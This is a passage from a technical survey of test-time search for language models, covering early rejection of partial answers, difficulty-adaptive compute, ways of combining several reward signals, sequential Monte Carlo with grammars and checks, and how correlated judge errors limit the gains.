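A search can also save compute by abandoning candidates before they are finished. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) does this for best-of-n, using a reward model to score the unfinished answers. In one example, stopping weak answers early would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. That figure assumes an ideal cut-off equal to the partial score of the answer that eventually wins, which is unknown during the search.

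Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, apply the idea within each step of a beam search. The generator writes the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each candidate step, a process reward model scores these fragments, and the generator completes only the highest-scoring ones. If every token contributed independently to the score, the correlation between the scores of a fragment of $\tau$ tokens and the full step of $L$ tokens would be $\sqrt{\tau/L}$, so a correlation of 0.8 would require 64% of the step. They measured a correlation above 0.9 after 64 tokens.

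They report using 1.4 to 9 times fewer operations without losing accuracy, but their detailed results include some clear losses. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on SAT-MATH, a set of school-level questions. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the total operations in units of $10^{18}$.

| Candidates | No early rejection | Rejection after 64 tokens | Rejection after 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
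| 4 | 37.1%, 1.3 | 32.6%, 0.2 | 34.6%, 0.2 |
| 8 | 38.8%, 7.5 | 35.8%, 1.1 | 38.3%, 0.9 |
| 16 | 39.6%, 15.5 | 38.8%, 4.3 | 39.1%, 3.9 |
| 64 | 43.1%, 80.3 | 42.8%, 49.6 | 40.6%, 45.9 |

With only four candidates, early rejection lowered accuracy by several points. But some of the compute it saves can go toward generating more candidates. Eight candidates with rejection after 128 tokens did better than four without rejection and used about a third less compute. With Qwen2.5-3B, which tends to write longer and more exploratory solutions, early rejection usually raised accuracy. Cheshmi and colleagues warn that the method could discard good answers when early scores predict final quality poorly, as may happen in creative writing or in code that the generator later revises.

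Another way to save compute is to judge fewer steps. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports 45.0% accuracy on MATH-500 for a search that judged every candidate step, using 64 judge calls. Filtering the steps first reduced this to 58 calls and raised accuracy to 47.6%. Adding a learned score to choose which steps to judge raised accuracy to 51.8% with 54 calls.

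### Spending less on easy requests

Easy requests often need no search. In 2024, Snell and colleagues tested how much a system gains by adapting its search to each question's difficulty. They sorted MATH problems into five levels by how often the generator solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse with a larger budget, probably because it exploited errors in the reward model. Beam search beat best-of-n on the next two levels, and no method helped much on the hardest. By choosing the best search method for each level, they nearly matched best-of-64 with 16 generated answers.

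This fourfold saving excludes the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per question, 128 times as many as the search itself. For questions without known answers, Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from the reward model's scores on the same number of answers. They also measured the budget in generated answers, which excludes the compute used to run the reward model.

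A system can use less compute by generating a few answers first and stopping if they agree. If it stops after four answers on 60% of requests and generates 40 on the rest, it averages 18.4 answers per request, 54% fewer than if it always generated 40. The risk is that all four answers contain the same mistake.

With a pass/fail check, a search can stop at the first accepted answer, since further attempts do not improve precision. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that this saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate. Giving the saved compute to unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points.

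*CoBa* (2026) treats the whole search as a series of decisions about whether to generate another answer, run a judgement that uses little or much compute, or stop. Its experiments compare the accuracy and compute use of fixed policies for making these decisions.

Adaptive methods also need a fair comparison with giving the generator more tokens for its first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) makes this comparison with equal budgets. In its method, the generator checks some of its own answers, and the system weighs the mistakes that checking would correct against the correct answers it would make wrong.

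## Using several rewards in one search

Different rewards miss different errors, so a search can catch more of them by using several rewards at once. A compiler accepts programs that do the wrong thing, while a learned model may give a high score to a program that doesn't run. The benefit depends on how the search combines the scores, when it computes each one, and whether the rewards tend to fail on the same answers.

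### Rules for combining scores

Suppose a search has to choose between two programs. Program A passes the hard check but gets only 0.4 from a learned reward model. Program B fails the check but gets 0.95. Three common rules give these results:

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by the check, then rank by the learned score | 0.4 | discarded | A |
| Multiply the scores, counting pass as 1 and fail as 0 | 0.4 | 0 | A |
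| Add them, with weights of 0.3 for the check and 0.7 for the learned score | 0.58 | 0.665 | B |

A high learned score can make up for a failed check in the sum, but not in the filter or the product. In this example, A wins under the sum if the check's weight is above about 0.355. If learned scores lie between 0 and 1, any weight above one half ensures that every program that passes the check beats every program that fails it.

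Multiplying two graded scores favours answers that balance them. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher average than two scores of 0.4, but a lower product (0.09 against 0.16). This preference for balance disappears if the rewards are exponentiated before they are multiplied, as in the target distribution described earlier. The product of $e^{\lambda_1r_1}$ and $e^{\lambda_2r_2}$ is $e^{\lambda_1r_1+\lambda_2r_2}$, which ranks answers exactly as the weighted sum $\lambda_1r_1+\lambda_2r_2$ does.

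The best rule depends on how often the check is wrong. Suppose the learned score $s$ is the true probability that a program is correct before the check runs, and the two rewards make their errors independently. If the check accepts a share $t$ of correct programs and $f$ of wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a program is correct:

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{t}{f}\ \text{ after a pass},\qquad \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1-t}{1-f}\ \text{ after a failure}$$

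| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Chance that A is correct | Chance that B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 75% | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 73% | 83% |

A filter is therefore right for a proof checker, but it can discard the better candidate if the check often rejects correct answers. The calculation also requires the learned score to be calibrated, so that, for example, 95% of programs with a score of 0.95 are correct. *SWE-RM* (2025), a study of learned verifiers for software, argues that developers should measure a verifier's accuracy and calibration as well as how much it improves a search.

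Weighted sums are common in tree search. In AlphaLLM, as Wei and colleagues describe it, the value of a node is

$$Q=\beta_1V+\beta_2R^{\text{PRM}}+\beta_3R^{\text{ORM}}$$

where $V$ estimates future success, $R^{\text{PRM}}$ is a process reward, $R^{\text{ORM}}$ is an outcome reward, and the three constants set how much each counts. RethinkMCTS, a search for code, similarly combines the results of running a program with the language model's own assessment. rStar-Math works more like a filter. It requires each step of a solution to come with Python code that runs, and a process preference model, trained on pairs of better and worse steps, scores the steps that remain.

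A weighted sum also suits rewards that measure different goals, since the weights set the trade-off. Shen and colleagues found that a search guided by only one goal can do worse on another. In their mathematics experiments, guiding the search by a value model for accuracy raised accuracy from 68.5% to 79.9% but lowered the score for engaging explanations from 0.51 to 0.46. Guiding it by engagement instead raised the engagement score to 0.72 but accuracy only to 70.1%. Training the generator for both goals and then searching for accuracy alone gave 80.0% accuracy and an engagement score of 0.86.

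### Sequential Monte Carlo

A search can apply cheap rewards at every token and save costly ones for the few prefixes it has kept. Sequential Monte Carlo does this with a fixed number of prefixes, called particles, each of which has a weight. In the version by Loula and colleagues, the cheap reward is a grammar and the costly one is a check such as running the program so far. The method repeats three steps:

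1. *Extend.* The generator adds a token to each particle, choosing only from tokens that the grammar permits.
2. *Reweight.* The method runs the costly check on each particle and updates its weight.
3. *Resample.* It draws a new set of particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. A particle with a high weight may appear several times, while one with a low weight may disappear. All the new particles then get the same weight.

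Particles can advance by more than one token at a time. For Python programs, Loula and colleagues extend each particle by a whole line, so that the check always compares programs at similar points.

When token $a$ extends prefix $s$, the weight changes as follows:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}\cdot L(s)\cdot\frac{\Phi(sa)}{\Phi(s)}$$

$L(s)$ is the total probability the generator gave to the permitted tokens, and $\Phi$ is the score from the compute-heavy check. For a pass/fail check, the fraction stays at 1 until the prefix fails, and then the weight becomes zero. If a graded score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the weight grows by half. Over a whole answer, the intermediate scores cancel, so only the finished answer's score affects the target.

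The factor $L(s)$ corrects the distortion that masking causes. In the earlier example with five-bit strings, masking produces 00000 half the time. After the first 0, the generator gives only half its probability to the permitted bit at each of the four remaining positions, so 00000 ends with a weight of 1/16. Every string that starts with 1 keeps a weight of 1. The weighted share of 00000 is therefore

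$$\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac1{16}}{\frac12\cdot\frac1{16}+\frac12\cdot1}=\frac1{17}$$

which is the correct probability.

Suppose four partial SQL queries have weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, and the slow check finds that the last one uses a column from the wrong table. Its weight drops to zero, and the other three add up to 1.8. Each of the four places in the new set then has a 50% chance of going to the first query, a 33% chance of going to the second and a 17% chance of going to the third. Beam search would always keep the highest-scoring queries, but here the third query has a 52% chance of being picked at least once.

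Resampling too often would reduce variety for no benefit, so the method resamples only when the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, falls below a chosen fraction of the number of particles. The effective sample size equals the number of particles when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when one particle has nearly all the weight. In the example, it is about 2.6 for 4 particles.

Without resampling, the method becomes importance sampling, which generates complete answers and uses the weights only at the end. With enough particles, both methods approach the same target distribution, but the number that importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that masking produces. Resampling avoids much of this extra sampling by moving computation to better prefixes while the answers are still unfinished.

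### The contribution of each reward

Loula and colleagues tested the components separately on four tasks, using ten particles:

- In goal inference, the generator turned a description of a block-stacking puzzle into a formal goal. The costly check simulated a known plan and tested whether its result agreed with the goal written so far.
- For molecules, the generator wrote new ones in a text notation called SMILES, and the check looked for errors in the unfinished molecule. The final score was a standard measure of drug-likeness from 0 to 1.
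- For data science, it wrote Python programs for the DS-1000 benchmark. The check ran the complete statements so far on a test case and looked for runtime errors. This task used no grammar because the generator already wrote valid Python reliably.
- For SQL, it answered questions from Spider, and the check confirmed that the columns belonged to the queried tables.

The generator had 70 billion parameters for data science and eight billion for the other tasks. Each score in the table is an average over the answers, weighted if the method assigns weights.

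| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Grammar and correction for masking | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Grammar and costly check at the end | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Grammar, correction and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Grammar, correction and costly check, no resampling | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
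| Full method | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Resampling made the largest difference in goal inference. Without the compute-intensive check, it raised the score from 0.083 to 0.401, and adding the check raised it only to 0.419. Using more particles did not make up for leaving out resampling. With 50 particles, the grammar and correction scored 0.069 without resampling and 0.595 with it. The check mattered more with a weaker, one-billion-parameter generator, where the full method scored 0.125 with the check and 0.052 without it.

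For molecules, resampling helped only with the compute-intensive check. It then raised the score from 0.404 to 0.577, probably because the search could replace an invalid molecule early with a copy of a better one. Without the check, resampling slightly lowered the score, from 0.228 to 0.205.

In data science, the check gave the larger gain, raising the score from 0.213 to 0.346, and resampling added another 0.061. In SQL, correcting the masking raised the score from 0.559 to 0.597, and the check then raised it further to 0.618, while resampling made almost no difference.

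These gains required a modest amount of extra time. The slower checks took an average of 11 milliseconds per token in goal inference and 7 in data science, and rarely more than about 30 in any task. They also ran on ordinary processors, which cost less than the graphics processors that run the generator. The search often needed fewer particles, too. For molecules, the full method scored 0.552 with five particles, while the version without resampling scored 0.389 with 50.

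Small generators also benefited. With an eight-billion-parameter generator, the full method scored 0.285 on data science, while the 70-billion-parameter generator alone scored 0.213. However, two of the checks use information that a person may not have. The goal inference check needs a plan that reaches the goal, and the data science check needs a test case, although it detects only crashes, not wrong results.

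For molecules, the weights also became a better indication of quality. The correlation between an answer's share of the weight and its score was 0.22 with only the grammar and correction, 0.57 with the check and 0.83 with the full method. For SQL, the correlation was about 0.8 in all three cases.

### Graded rewards and look-ahead

Sequential Monte Carlo also works with graded rewards, such as scores from a process reward model. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use 16 particles and reweight them after each block of text. Blocks are 512 tokens long for mathematics and science and 64 for code. For code, the reward combines unit tests with a score for valid syntax, weighted at 0.3.

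Their target multiplies the rewards of all the prefixes, so early scores continue to count. If every block gets a reward of 0.8, the product is 0.51 for an answer with three blocks and 0.33 for one with five. The scale of the rewards can therefore favor short answers. With Loula and colleagues' formula, both answers would end with the same factor of 0.8.

A prefix with a high reward so far may still lead to a poor completion, so the method adds look-ahead. Resampling leaves several copies of some particles. For each copy with a low reward, the generator proposes a different last block. The method then generates two continuations from both the old and the new version to estimate their future rewards. A higher estimate for the new version makes it more likely to replace the old one, as in the MCMC methods for grammars.

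The table shows the share of HumanEval problems that three seven-billion-parameter generators solved:

| Generator | One sample | Best-of-n by probability | Sequential Monte Carlo | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9% | 60.9% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9% | 51.2% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 41.5% | 43.3% | 62.8% | 78.1% |

The last two columns use the same reward, so the difference of 9 to 15 percentage points comes from look-ahead and from rewriting weak copies, which also take extra tokens. Giving the simpler method more particles did not close the gap on a subset of 82 problems. It levelled off at about 73%, while the version with look-ahead reached 94% with about 144,000 tokens per problem.

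The comparison with best-of-n is less informative because best-of-n ranked the programs by the generator's own probability. It might have done much better using the tests. Unit tests also decide whether the final program counts as correct, and any test that both guides the search and scores the result would inflate the accuracy. On GPQA, where a learned model guided the search instead of tests, the gains were smaller. Look-ahead beat the simpler method with all three generators, but with DeepSeek-Math-7B it scored 42.4%, below the 43.0% from sampling at a low temperature.

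### Tests and a learned verifier for software

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines tests with a learned verifier to choose between proposed bug fixes. One trained model writes new tests for each bug. The verifier, a second trained model, reads the bug report, the record of the generator's work and the final fix, then estimates the probability that the fix is correct.

The new tests and the learned verifier have different weaknesses. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct fixes from the wrong ones, so many fixes tied. For a few problems, up to 10% of the tests accepted a wrong fix and rejected a correct one. The learned verifier can separate tied fixes, but its score depended heavily on the generator's description of its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained a verifier on the fixes alone, the share of bugs solved fell from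 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failure, the verifier accepted a wrong fix, and its attention was highest on passages where the generator had written that the problem was solved.

The combined method first keeps the fixes with the highest learned scores. Among these, it keeps the ones that pass the most of the project's existing tests. It then ranks the remaining fixes by

$$\text{score}=\text{number of new tests passed}+\text{learned score}$$

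In this step, the learned score only breaks ties between fixes that pass the same number of tests, because it lies between 0 and 1 and is added to a whole number of passed tests. A fix that passes seven tests and has a learned score of 0.4 gets 7.4, while one that passes six and has a learned score of 0.95 gets 6.95.

They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified with 26 attempts per bug from a 32-billion-parameter generator:

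| How the fix was chosen | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Learned verifier | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Coverage: at least one of the 26 is correct | 64.4% |

Each reward alone produced a little under a third of the gain a perfect judge would have produced, and the two together produced more than half. Current systems solve far more of these bugs, but the comparison still shows that the two rewards provide different information. *SWE-RM* reports that another system, DeepSWE, also improved its results by combining the two kinds of reward.

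The learned verifier solved 47.4% with only the existing tests, and adding the new tests raised this by 3.6 percentage points to 51.0%. Without the initial selection by learned score, the result fell to 49.8%, probably because faulty tests could then promote bad fixes. More judging was a better use of compute than more attempts at a fix. Increasing the attempts from 16 to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test writer raised it to 49.3% and usually used less compute.

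### Pooling weak judges

When no program can check the answers, a search can combine many learned judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combines 33 reward models and prompted language models. Its method, Weaver, gives more weight to the more accurate judges and estimates their accuracy mostly without labelled answers.

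It can do this by measuring how often the judges agree. Suppose each of three judges is as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones, and the judges make their errors independently. Two judges that are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ then agree with probability $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$. If the three judges are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, the first two agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the last two on 56%.

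The calculation also works in reverse. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For the first judge, $0.48\times0.16/0.12=0.64$, and the square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of $(1+0.8)/2=90\%$. This requires no labelled answers, but it does assume that the judges are right more often than not.

Weaver uses a more general version. It converts all scores to pass or fail, drops the least useful judges, and allows each judge to have different error rates on correct and wrong answers. It estimates how often the generator is right from a small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the votes into a probability that each answer is correct. The researchers also tried fitting separate models to questions of different difficulty, but they measured difficulty by the share of correct answers, which is unknown for a new request.

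They tested Weaver on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage: at least one of the 100 is correct | 91.9% |

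The plain average did worse than the single reward model and hardly better than taking one answer at random. The best and worst judges differed in quality by up to 37.5 percentage points, and an average gives them equal influence.

Weighting explains only part of the difference between 69.1% and 87.7%, because the two methods also used different judges. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave both methods the same judges, Weaver's advantage was 2.4 to 10.1 points. Combining more judges improved on the best single judge by up to 8.5%, but each additional judge helped less. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to judges that share biases on hard questions.

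Running all these judges takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. The small model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut compute by more than 97%.

### Errors that the rewards share

A second reward helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose 10% of the generator's answers are correct and two checks each accept all of these, along with 10% of the wrong answers. If the search requires an answer to pass both, the result depends on the correlation between their errors:

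| Checks | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 53% |
| Two, with independent errors | 1% | 92% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 67% |
| Two, with identical errors | 10% | 53% |

Even a moderate correlation between the rewards' errors removes most of the benefit of combining them. Language models used as judges often make correlated errors, as Iyengar's experiment with eight of them showed. Requiring answers to pass several checks can also make the search lose correct ones. If two checks each independently reject 10% of correct answers, together they reject 19%.

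Shared errors can also distort accuracy estimates that are based on agreement. If the judge that is right 90% of the time is combined with two identical copies of the judge that is right 60% of the time, the copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the better judge 58% of the time. The calculation for three judges would then give an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and only 58% for the better judge. Two copies among 33 judges would distort the weights less, but a large group of judges built from the same base model, or trained on the same data, could distort them in this way.

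Rewards that work in different ways are less likely to share errors. For example, a confident description of a bug fix can raise the learned verifier's score, but it has no effect on a test that runs the code. Avoiding shared errors becomes more important as the search gets stronger. If two rewards each independently give a top score to one worthless answer in 1,000, only one worthless answer in a million gets a top score from both. If they overrate the same answers, the rate stays at one in 1,000, and over-optimisation begins after the same number of candidates as with one reward.
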